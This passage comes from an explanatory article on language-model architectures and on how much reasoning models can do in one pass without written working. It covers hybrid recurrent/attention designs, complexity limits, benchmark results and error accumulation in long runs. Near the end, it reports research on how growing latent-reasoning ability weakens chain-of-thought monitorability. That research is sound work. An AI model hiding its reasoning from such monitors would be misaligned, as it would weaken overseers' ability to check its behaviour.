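| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63 | 18.3 | 17.9 |

Part of LFM2-2.6B's lead comes from its smaller size, so the slowdown on longer texts is better evidence of the architecture's effect. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens slowed Llama by 35 percent and LFM2-2.6B by 11 percent. Gemma, which has no convolutions, slowed by only 2 percent because most of its layers use a sliding window, in which attention reads only the most recent tokens.

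For the newer LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the website AI Beat reports 253 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max and about 30 on an iPhone.

LFM2 performs well for its size. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, LFM2-2.6B scored 64.4, against 60.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 72.3 for Qwen3-4B. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, LFM2-2.6B scored 63.6, against 41.2 for Llama-3.2-3B and 85.6 for Qwen3-4B. Liquid AI ran these tests itself. The results can't isolate the effect of convolutions, because the models also differ in size and training data. Qwen3-4B, for example, was trained on more than three times as much text as LFM2-2.6B.

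The company's search for a design is more informative. Its researchers trained candidates that combined attention with short convolutions, sliding windows and several kinds of recurrent layer. They scored each candidate on more than 50 internal tests and measured its speed and memory use on a phone and a laptop. The search repeatedly produced designs that combined short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding recurrent layers did not improve overall quality and usually made the model slower or larger.

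Liquid AI's chief technology officer, Mathias Lechner, describes the opposite experiment in *Flipping the Script*. When the team removed the short convolutions, scores on some internal tests showed "a significant drop". Lechner concludes that certain abilities need some form of local mixing besides attention, whether from convolutions, recurrence or a sliding window. The post gives no figures and does not identify the tests.

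Lechner also suggests that convolutions may account for most of the performance of recurrent designs, many of which contain a short convolution. A recurrent layer stores values under keys. If it computes both from the same token, it can learn little beyond linking the token to itself. A convolution mixes the previous token into the key, so the layer can store the fact that one word followed another.

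These findings apply to small models under a phone's limits on time and memory. A recurrent layer that is too slow for a phone may still be worth using in a data centre.

### Recurrent layers and their fixed-size state

Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function at every token to the state they carried forward, so training had to process the text in order. The recurrent layers in current hybrids use linear updates, which chips can compute in parallel.

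In most of these layers the state is a matrix *S*. One of the simplest rules belongs to Lightning Attention, which *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes as

*S*ₜ = γ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

The product *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ is a matrix that stores the value *v*ₜ under the key *k*ₜ. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a query, which returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so older entries fade. In Mamba, a 2023 design, how quickly the state fades and how much of the new input enters it depend on the current token instead.

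Both rules only add to a fading state, which causes trouble when a value changes. If a program sets *x* to 3 and later to 5, Lightning Attention stores both numbers under the same key and returns a mixture. Gated DeltaNet removes the old value first:

*S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − βₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, and the key has length 1. The term in brackets erases a fraction βₜ of what the state stores under that key, and αₜ makes everything else fade. When βₜ is 1, the old value disappears and the layer returns 5.

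A recurrent layer's state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. In Olmo Hybrid, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, each Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1.1 MB. An attention layer with 8 KV heads of dimension 128 stores 134 MB for a text of 32,768 tokens.

### Which recurrent layers can track the cups

Saving memory does not by itself remove the limit on serial depth. A convolution is a weighted sum, and TC0 circuits can add *n* numbers in a fixed number of levels. A fixed stack of convolutional and attention layers therefore stays in TC0, under the same assumptions about precision as for a transformer, so one pass of LFM2 has the same theoretical upper bound as one pass of an ordinary transformer.

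Mamba carries a state through the whole text, but it is also limited to TC0. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved this for Mamba and an earlier design called S4, as Merrill, Li and colleagues recount in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). The limit follows from Mamba's update rule, which multiplies each number in the state by a factor and adds something to it, but never moves a number to a different place. A token's effect on the final state is therefore its input times all the later factors, and the order of the factors does not change their product. TC0 circuits can multiply *n* numbers, so they can compute every token's contribution at once and add up the results.

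Tracking shuffled cups requires swaps, which do move numbers. Gated DeltaNet can make them after a small change that Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed, which replaces βₜ with 2βₜ. Suppose the state holds the labels of two cups, (1, 2), and a token produces the key (1, −1)/√2 and a value of zero. With αₜ and βₜ at 1, the two versions of the rule give different results:

| Rule | Matrix that multiplies the state | New state |
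|---|---|---|
| *I* − *kk*ᵀ | Every entry is ½ | (1.5, 1.5) |
| *I* − 2*kk*ᵀ | First row 0, 1; second row 1, 0 | (2, 1) |

The original rule averages the two labels, which loses track of which cup was where, while the doubled rule swaps them. For five cups, the state holds five labels, and the instruction "swap places 1 and 3" produces a key with 1/√2 in place 1, −1/√2 in place 3 and zeros elsewhere. A single layer can apply any number of these instructions in sequence, apart from rounding errors. Tracking five cups through swaps alone is NC1-complete. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed stack of attention layers can track the cups through lists of every length, as this recurrent layer can.

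Multiplying the matrices of two updates gives a matrix of the same size, so the chip can merge updates in pairs, as in the doubling method for transformers, and training stays parallel. The same property limits which problems the layer can solve. According to Merrill and colleagues, DeltaNet can solve only those in a class called PNC1, which contains NC1 but lies within NC. Adding such recurrent layers therefore answers the argument from shuffled cups, but it doesn't answer the stronger argument from P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

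### Why a fixed state loses exact recall

A model with a fixed-size state cannot recall everything in a long enough prompt. Suppose the prompt lists *m* bits and then asks for one of them. The list has 2ᵐ possible versions, and the state has to differ for each one, because the question comes last and could be about any bit. Once *m* exceeds the number of bits in the state, a purely recurrent model must get some answers wrong. This proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

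In practice, recall gets worse well before the state is full. The state of each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds almost 9 million bits, while a text of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 1.7 million. But each of the layer's 30 heads uses keys that are 96 numbers long, and at most 96 such keys can be at right angles to one another. If a head stores more entries than that, a query for one value also returns traces of other values. Lechner cites work by a colleague, Rom Parnichkun, which found that many recurrent designs fall short of their theoretical memory capacity.

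A few attention layers can recover most of the lost performance. Researchers at Meta tested this in the most systematic comparison so far, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026). They used the same amount of computation to train each of five designs, all with about a billion parameters. One hybrid alternates between attention and Mamba layers, and the other runs attention and Mamba side by side within two of its layers. In the table, loss measures errors in predicting text, so lower is better, and accuracy is the average over five standard tests.

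| Design | Layers | Cache for 8,000 tokens | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 attention | 256 MiB | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| Sliding window | 3 full attention, 13 windowed | 63 MiB | 2.724 | 53.8% |
| Mamba | 13 Mamba | 13 MiB | 2.736 | 53.5% |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 2 attention, 11 Mamba | 43 MiB | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, mixed layers | 2 mixed, 11 Mamba | 38 MiB | 2.709 | 54.9% |

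Mamba predicts text slightly better than the transformer here, but it did badly when Bae and colleagues fine-tuned the models on tasks that depend on details. It scored 13.1 on summarizing government reports, compared with 20.6 for the transformer, and 36.5 on the question-answering test TriviaQA, compared with 51.9. The hybrid with two separate attention layers came close to the transformer on both, scoring 19.6 and 51.7.

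They also hid a seven-digit number in a long text and asked each model for it. All had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the transformer almost never found the number, and the Mamba and sliding-window models often missed it when it was far back. Both hybrids kept finding it in texts up to about one and a half times the training length.

Bae and colleagues got the best predictions from equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers, but they recommend making about one layer in six an attention layer for a better balance of quality and speed. Hybrids with attention in the first layers did worse than a pure transformer or pure Mamba, perhaps because early attention spreads almost evenly over the whole text and conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby tokens.

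### What Olmo Hybrid adds in theory

Olmo Hybrid, published in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to get both benefits at once. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet with the doubled βₜ, and the fourth uses attention. Merrill and colleagues prove that this mixture can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They call it state-based recall, and a short program illustrates it:

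1. The program defines a list of bits.
2. It sets five variables to positions in the list.
3. It swaps the values of the variables many times.
4. It asks for the bit at the position that the first variable now holds.

A transformer cannot follow the swaps at every length if TC0 differs from NC1, and a recurrent model cannot store a long enough list. In the hybrid, recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and an attention layer can then look up the bit. Attention can also come first and fetch the five bits, which recurrent layers then swap.

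With filler tokens in the prompt, the same hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, such as deciding whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. The proof uses Barrington's method. Attention translates the problem into a list of swaps, and the recurrent layers carry them out.

Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts on programs with up to 64 swaps and 64 bits. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps rose, the recurrent model's fell as the list got longer, and the hybrid stayed almost perfect on all the tasks. For the tasks with swaps, the training programs also showed the values of variables at intermediate points. Ordinary text rarely includes such values, so a language model might not learn the skill as easily.

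### The comparison with Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, an existing transformer with 6.8 billion. Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention with a window of 4,096 tokens in three quarters of its layers, and the hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings.

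The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer training tokens to predict web text as well as Olmo 3, and 49 percent fewer to match its score on MMLU. After a second stage of training on selected data, it led in all five groups of tests the team had used during development. It led by 3.6 points on multiple-choice science questions but by only 0.8 on programming. On four tests the team had set aside, it scored clearly higher on two and 0.1 points lower on each of the other two.

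The largest gain was on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid also used a different method for handling positions in long texts. With Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, so less than half of the 14-point lead comes from replacing the layers. On texts of 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored about three points higher than the hybrid.

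To estimate what would happen at other sizes, the team trained transformers and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each on five amounts of text. They fitted the results to a standard formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The clearest difference was in *B*, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Because β is only about 0.22, a small difference in *B* corresponds to a large difference in data. The transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens to bring the last term down to the same value.

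The team projects savings of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion, based on a more flexible fit. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models used in the fit. At 10²² training operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

### Whether state tracking explains the gains

Merrill and colleagues suggest why a model that can compute more should need less data. They treat language modelling as many small tasks, some common and some rare. A model that can represent a task exactly learns it from a moderate number of examples, while one that cannot needs more because it has to memorize separate cases. The theory predicts a lower *B* and unchanged exponents, which matches their results, but they call it simplified and allow that other advantages, such as more stable training, may contribute.

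The hybrids in the Meta comparison combine attention with Mamba, so they remain in TC0 and, like a transformer, cannot track the cups at every length. They still predicted text better than the transformer with the same training computation. Mixing two kinds of layer therefore seems to help even when it adds no ability to track state.

Merrill and colleagues found that Mamba hybrids performed worse than the transformer at every size, which would support their explanation. But their pure Mamba model with a billion parameters needed 2.39 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 0.68 for the transformer. Bae and colleagues found the two designs almost equal, so a gap this large suggests a problem with the training setup more than a weakness of Mamba. Training the same Gated DeltaNet hybrid with and without the doubled βₜ would test the explanation more fairly.

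Better predictions also did not make Olmo Hybrid better at long reasoning. After the team trained it and Olmo 3 on written chains of thought, Olmo Hybrid scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU but 2.4 points lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. After two further training stages that taught the models to answer without a chain of thought, Olmo Hybrid scored 10.2 on AIME 2025 and Olmo 3 scored 20.4. The team had reused a training recipe and most of the data from Olmo 3, and expects a recipe and data adapted to the hybrid to narrow the gap.

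Rounding errors were another difficulty because they can build up as the state passes from token to token. To get reliable answers, the team at first had to switch off an optimization, which cut the hybrid's speed on 32,000-token outputs from 1,499 tokens per second per chip to 654, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Later software updates recovered much of the lost speed.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

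The Chinese company MiniMax is the most prominent developer to have tried a hybrid at scale and then returned to full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, combined Lightning Attention with full attention. Its next main series began in October 2025 with M2, a 230-billion-parameter model that uses full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it turned out to have "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to connect several pieces of information. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but could not tell whether the tests would still be reliable for a bigger model.

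Sun's other reasons concern software. Many recurrent designs are memory-bound even during training, and they tolerate rounding much less well than attention does. Two common ways to save time are also harder to apply:

- Services often reuse the KV cache of a prompt's opening when another request begins the same way. They can cut a KV cache at any token, but they can reuse a recurrent state only from points where they saved a copy.
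- In speculative decoding, a system drops rejected tokens by deleting their cache entries. A recurrent state has already absorbed those tokens, so the system has to restore an earlier copy.

Sun considers all of these problems solvable.

The evidence on recall is weaker than the decision suggests, because MiniMax has given no scores for the reasoning deficits of its Lightning Attention models. The figures in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) come from a different experiment, in which the company replaced some of M2's full attention with sliding windows. At 32,000 tokens, both versions scored 99 on a RULER task of finding the most common words in a text. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the windowed version 72. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. In agent tests, the windowed version scored 5 points higher on simulated retail support and 11 points lower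 on telecom support.

Xiaomi reached the opposite conclusion. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), models that mix sliding windows with full attention matched or beat models that use only full attention, once each head could learn to give every token little weight. Sun attributes M2's problem to MiniMax introducing the windows late in pretraining, rather than to the lack of this feature. By then, some heads had already learned to fetch information from far back, and further training could hardly change them. A model that has windows from the beginning might avoid this.

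### What later large models use

MiniMax later moved from full attention to sparse attention. Its M3, released in June 2026, first selects blocks of earlier tokens and then scores only the tokens in those blocks. MiniMax reports that, on a text of a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token and decodes more than 15 times as fast. Sparse attention gives up less than recurrence does, because the KV cache still contains every token and the model can look up any of them exactly. However, the cache takes up as much storage as it does with full attention.

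Other developers chose recurrent layers. Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, uses a variant of DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and attention in the rest, so its cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with attention in every layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2 in 85 percent of its sequence-mixing layers. Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3-Next and kept it for Qwen 3.5 in 2026.

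Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not double βₜ, so their recurrent layers can erase and overwrite values but cannot swap them exactly. These models therefore reduce memory traffic but lack the theoretical ability of Olmo Hybrid's layers to track five cups.

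## How much current models can do in one pass

The theorems about a single pass show what a model could or could not do with suitable weights, but not what existing models have learned to do. To measure how much the limit constrains existing models, researchers make them answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. They rate each question's difficulty by the number of steps that depend on one another, or by the time a person would need to answer it.

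An answer of several tokens takes several passes, so these tests don't strictly measure a single pass. But an answer that is only a name or number leaves the model no room to write out intermediate results.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the model went through the steps. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. The proper steps are to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, but a model could also guess the United States because Johansson is American.

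### Chains of two, three and four facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt built a set of questions designed to prevent such shortcuts. Each fact the model has to recall counts as one hop. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The hops are from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska, and from Nebraska to goldenrod.

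The questions join unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have seen the combination before. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt also tried to leave out phrases such as "17th US president". A model can treat that phrase almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, which removes a hop from the question.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the filler columns, the numbers from 1 to 300 appeared between the question and the answer.

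| | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions.

Missing knowledge does not explain these scores. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on the chains, recalled 99.7 percent of the single facts. If recalling a fact inside a chain were as easy as recalling it alone, the model would get more than 99 percent of the two-hop questions right. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8 percent of all chains right.

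The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt limited responses to 20 tokens and counted any that came with reasoning as wrong, but he still estimates a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. To answer one test question, a model had to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Neither fact depends on the other, so a model can recall both at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right answer in all 128 attempts.

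Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without it.

Larger sets of similar questions showed the same pattern. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent right when the answer was the sum of two numerical facts, but only 7.3 percent when it had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 percent. These models easily name an element when given its atomic number, but do much worse when they must first work out the sum. This is good evidence that sequential steps are harder for a model than parallel ones.

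Parallel recall also gets worse as the number of facts grows, but more slowly. On sums of six facts, where the typical answer was about 288, three quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were within 10 of the correct number. Greenblatt had expected models to do better on the long sums.

### Mathematics without written working

For mathematics, Greenblatt collected 907 competition problems, mostly from Hungarian high school contests and MATHCOUNTS, an American middle school contest. Better-known problems were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the answers. It answered 80 to 90 percent of them immediately and did as well on hard ones as on easy ones.

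Opus 4.5 also estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a contest for strong American high school students. These estimates can be used to calculate a model's time horizon, the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of the whole set without written reasoning and 91 percent with it. When each problem was repeated five times in the prompt, still without written reasoning, it solved about half of those that would take a person three to four minutes.

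The minutes are rough estimates from a language model, so they are more useful for comparing models on one set of problems than for comparing results across sets.

### What filler and repetition add

Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on these problems from 45 to 51 percent. The content of the filler hardly mattered. Three hundred words of dummy Latin and several repetitions of the problem each gave 51 percent, and rows of dots gave 50.

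One reader suggested that the filler might help only by signaling that the question deserved a correct answer. Greenblatt therefore reworded the instructions, for instance by calling the numbers distractions, and the gain stayed the same. The gain corresponds to a time horizon about 1.3 times as long. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model tested that clearly benefited. Very long filler often lowered scores.

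Like the pause tokens described earlier, filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. When filler improves a model's answers, the model without it had not reached the limit of what its layers could do.

It is less obvious why extra width should help with a chain in which each fact depends on the one before. Word order may be part of the reason. In the question about Tesla, the words "What element has atomic number" come before the name, and no position can draw on later ones, so the network cannot work on the answer at those words. Every position in a second copy of the question can draw on the whole first copy, and filler positions can also draw on the complete question. Each position could work through the chain separately, and the last could combine the results. The experiments don't show whether models do this.

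### Accuracy by number of calculations

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 800 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. GSM8K's worked solutions mark each calculation, so one can count them. With one prompt, the model had to answer directly in at most 32 tokens. With the other, it had to reason and could use up to 2,048. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

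| Calculations in the solution | Questions | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 or 3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 questions, so its 7.1 percent is a single right answer. But the drop in accuracy from three calculations to four is large and is based on hundreds of questions.

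Memorized answers explain little of this. On a version of the test with new names and numbers, the model's score when answering directly fell from 39.9 to 30.4 percent, but its gain from reasoning grew from 54 to 60 percentage points.

The 32-token limit is a more serious problem. It leaves room for two or three short equations but not for seven. If a model sometimes ignored the instruction and wrote out some working, it would have done better on the short problems but not on the long ones, which would produce part of the same pattern. Long problems may also contain larger numbers and more to keep track of. Answers with reasoning also use far more computation in total, so we can't tell from the gap between the two columns how much is due to depth and how much to the amount of computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges.

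The paper also reports results for programming tasks, but they are inconsistent. The scores by difficulty imply that Qwen-2.5-32B solved about 16 percent of the tasks without reasoning, while the overall table gives 62 percent. The corresponding figures for GSM8K agree.

Kurtulush takes the idea of a depth bottleneck from Chen and colleagues' theorem about chained lookups, but the number of layers does not predict the scores well. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.1 percent of the GSM8K questions right with 28 layers, while Llama-3.1-8B got 13.8 percent with 32. Their different training evidently mattered more than the four extra layers.

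### From six minutes to forty

The most recent measurements show a much higher limit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, published its findings on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the institute's figures for mathematics in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed problems of about 6 minutes.

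That is nearly a sevenfold increase, whereas filler gave Opus 4.5 a 1.3-fold increase. If OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 is right, depth must have grown much less.

The comparison also shows that human solving time is a poor guide to serial depth. By the rough conversion used earlier for the brain, a student goes through about 480,000 neural steps in 40 minutes, while one pass of Gemma 3 27B allows about 800. Even ten times that depth would not be enough to retrace the student's thinking. Astra must reach the answer in far fewer serial steps, and the student probably spends much of the time reading, writing and making false starts.

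OpenAI's own research connects such gains mainly with pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. It also reports that some changes of architecture help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (5 December 2026), gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and adds that looping may increase the ability further.

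One reason to expect the connection is that pretraining tests what a model can do in one pass. Books and web pages often state a result without the working. To predict the number after "which comes to", a model has to calculate, recall or guess it without writing out any steps. A model that gets better at predicting such text has therefore improved at reasoning without written steps. The correlation doesn't show how it improved, though, because a base model with lower perplexity may also be larger, have more layers or have trained on more text.

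### How ability can grow while depth hardly does

A model can get further with the same number of layers if it has memorized some of the intermediate results. For example, a model that has memorized the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers gets 37 × 24 in a single lookup, while one that hasn't must work out 37 × 20 and 37 × 4 and add them. The same applies to standard sums, common factorizations and familiar types of competition problem. A strong student also knows many of these, but a model can store far more.

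Memorizing answers shortens a chain of reasoning, but the model still needs one. Suppose a model knows 1,000 starting facts and can follow each answer with any of 20 further questions. That makes 20,000 two-hop questions, 400,000 with three hops and 8 million with four. Storing every combination soon becomes impossible, so beyond a few hops the model has to work through the steps.

A network can replace some sequential steps with parallel ones. To check whether 391 is prime, a person might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before finding that 17 works. A network could try all these divisors at once, at different positions or in different parts of one vector, and then check whether any had succeeded. This would need only enough layers for one division and a comparison. A model that learns to search this way can solve problems that take a person many attempts, as long as the attempts don't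 depend on each other. Filler tokens would help by giving it more positions to use.

A network can also make better use of its layers. Suppose a 60-layer model works out Tesla's age at death by layer 40 but stores the names of the elements in layers 20 to 35. It has 20 layers left, but it cannot look up the element with that atomic number because the layers that store the names have already run. Further training could fix this by moving the first step earlier or by storing a second copy of the names in later layers. Looping through the layers or writing the age down also fixes it, because layers 20 to 35 then run again with the age available.

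*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was a real fact from pretraining. Both kinds of question take two hops, so a shortage of layers is not a good explanation for the failures. A fact that appears in many contexts during pretraining may be stored in several layers, while a short fine-tuning run may store a new fact in only one place.

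Familiarity with the facts also mattered in Greenblatt's tests, at least for one model. On a subset of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31 to 52 percent, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent.

### Telling a depth limit from a lack of training

The failures on four-hop questions at first look like a depth limit. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with filler fell from 60 percent on two hops to 34 percent on three. Another drop of the same proportion would have left it at about 19 percent on four hops, but it was near chance. All the models still failed with filler, but written reasoning let them answer almost all the questions correctly.

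Another of Greenblatt's experiments makes this reading less likely. Opus 4.5 received tables in the prompt that listed every possible answer for each hop, so it could look facts up instead of recalling them. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. It therefore has enough layers to do four lookups in a row. Depth may still limit how many facts it can recall in a row, because finding a matching entry in the prompt may take fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights.

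To settle whether depth is the limit, researchers would have to train models directly on long chains, with plenty of examples, and test them on new combinations. Depth would be the limit if the longest chain the models could manage increased with the number of layers, but hardly at all with width or further training. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment with the shuffled cups took this form and showed that depth was the limit for that task. A looped model with a variable number of rounds allows an even cleaner test. Thinking Machines Lab's research model improved with extra rounds, which is some evidence that it had too little depth without them.

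Comparisons between commercial models cannot isolate the effect of depth in this way, because developers change the size, the data and the number of layers together. But they can rule out depth as the cause of an earlier failure. If a newer model with about as many layers solves a problem in one pass, the older model had enough layers but lacked the right weights. GPT-4 failed nine out of ten two-hop questions, which for a time looked like a weakness of the architecture. If Astra really has at most twice GPT-4's depth, much of what its predecessors could not do in one pass was probably also due to their training.

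## Whether long runs of many passes work in practice

In principle, a model that writes down intermediate results can carry out any algorithm if every step is right. LeCun argues that real models make mistakes, and that over a long answer these build up until the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

LeCun made this argument in the same 2024 interview in which he criticised fixed computation per token. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is

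(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time. It completes 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. For an even chance at 10,000 steps, it would need an error rate of about 0.007 percent.

The formula also implies that raising accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent allows runs ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though the improvement is hard to notice on a short test.

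The calculation is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. It assumes that every step matters, but many tokens don't, since writing "so" instead of "therefore" cannot ruin a proof. More importantly, it assumes that errors are never repaired. If the model checks each step, catches 99 percent of its errors and redoes those steps, the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, and the chance of 10,000 correct steps rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 90 percent.

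In many tasks a model can also repair a mistake much later. If a run has a 0.1 percent chance of going off course at each step, and a 1 percent chance of getting back on course at each later step, it will be on course about 91 percent of the time, however long it lasts. Multiplying the separate probabilities no longer gives the right answer, because each step now depends on earlier ones.

Errors can also lead to more errors, because a model may build on a wrong result it reads in its own output, and may make more mistakes when the text already contains many. Arithmetic alone therefore cannot predict the outcome of a long run.

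### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. It tested them on four puzzles whose size the researchers could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river.

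On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. The paper concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but runs into the same fundamental limitations.

Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that the tests failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". In Lawsen's account, the models stopped because they were near the limit on how much they could write, some of the puzzles had no solution, and solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. A Hanoi solution, for example, is long, but a simple rule gives each move. A model could also show that it understands the puzzle by writing a program that prints the moves.

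The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive where it applies, but output limits explain only part of the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. At ten tokens per move, thirteen disks take 8,191 moves and about 80,000 tokens, more than many models could then write. But seven disks take only 127 moves, or about 1,300 tokens, and a later paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), reports that the models succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks.

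LeCun's formula does not explain such a sharp collapse either. The solution for seven disks is about twice as long as the one for six, so with a constant error rate the chance of success would be squared. A model that solved six disks 80 percent of the time would still solve seven about 64 percent of the time. A drop to nearly zero means that errors become more frequent as the text gets longer, or that the model stops working on the puzzle too early. The Apple researchers found some evidence of early stopping, since models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles even when they had not reached the token limit.

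### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Their system, MAKER, made a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

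When the model saw only this much text, its error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. This rules out the puzzle's size as the reason models failed when they tried to write the whole solution in one go. The long text they had to work from is a more likely cause.

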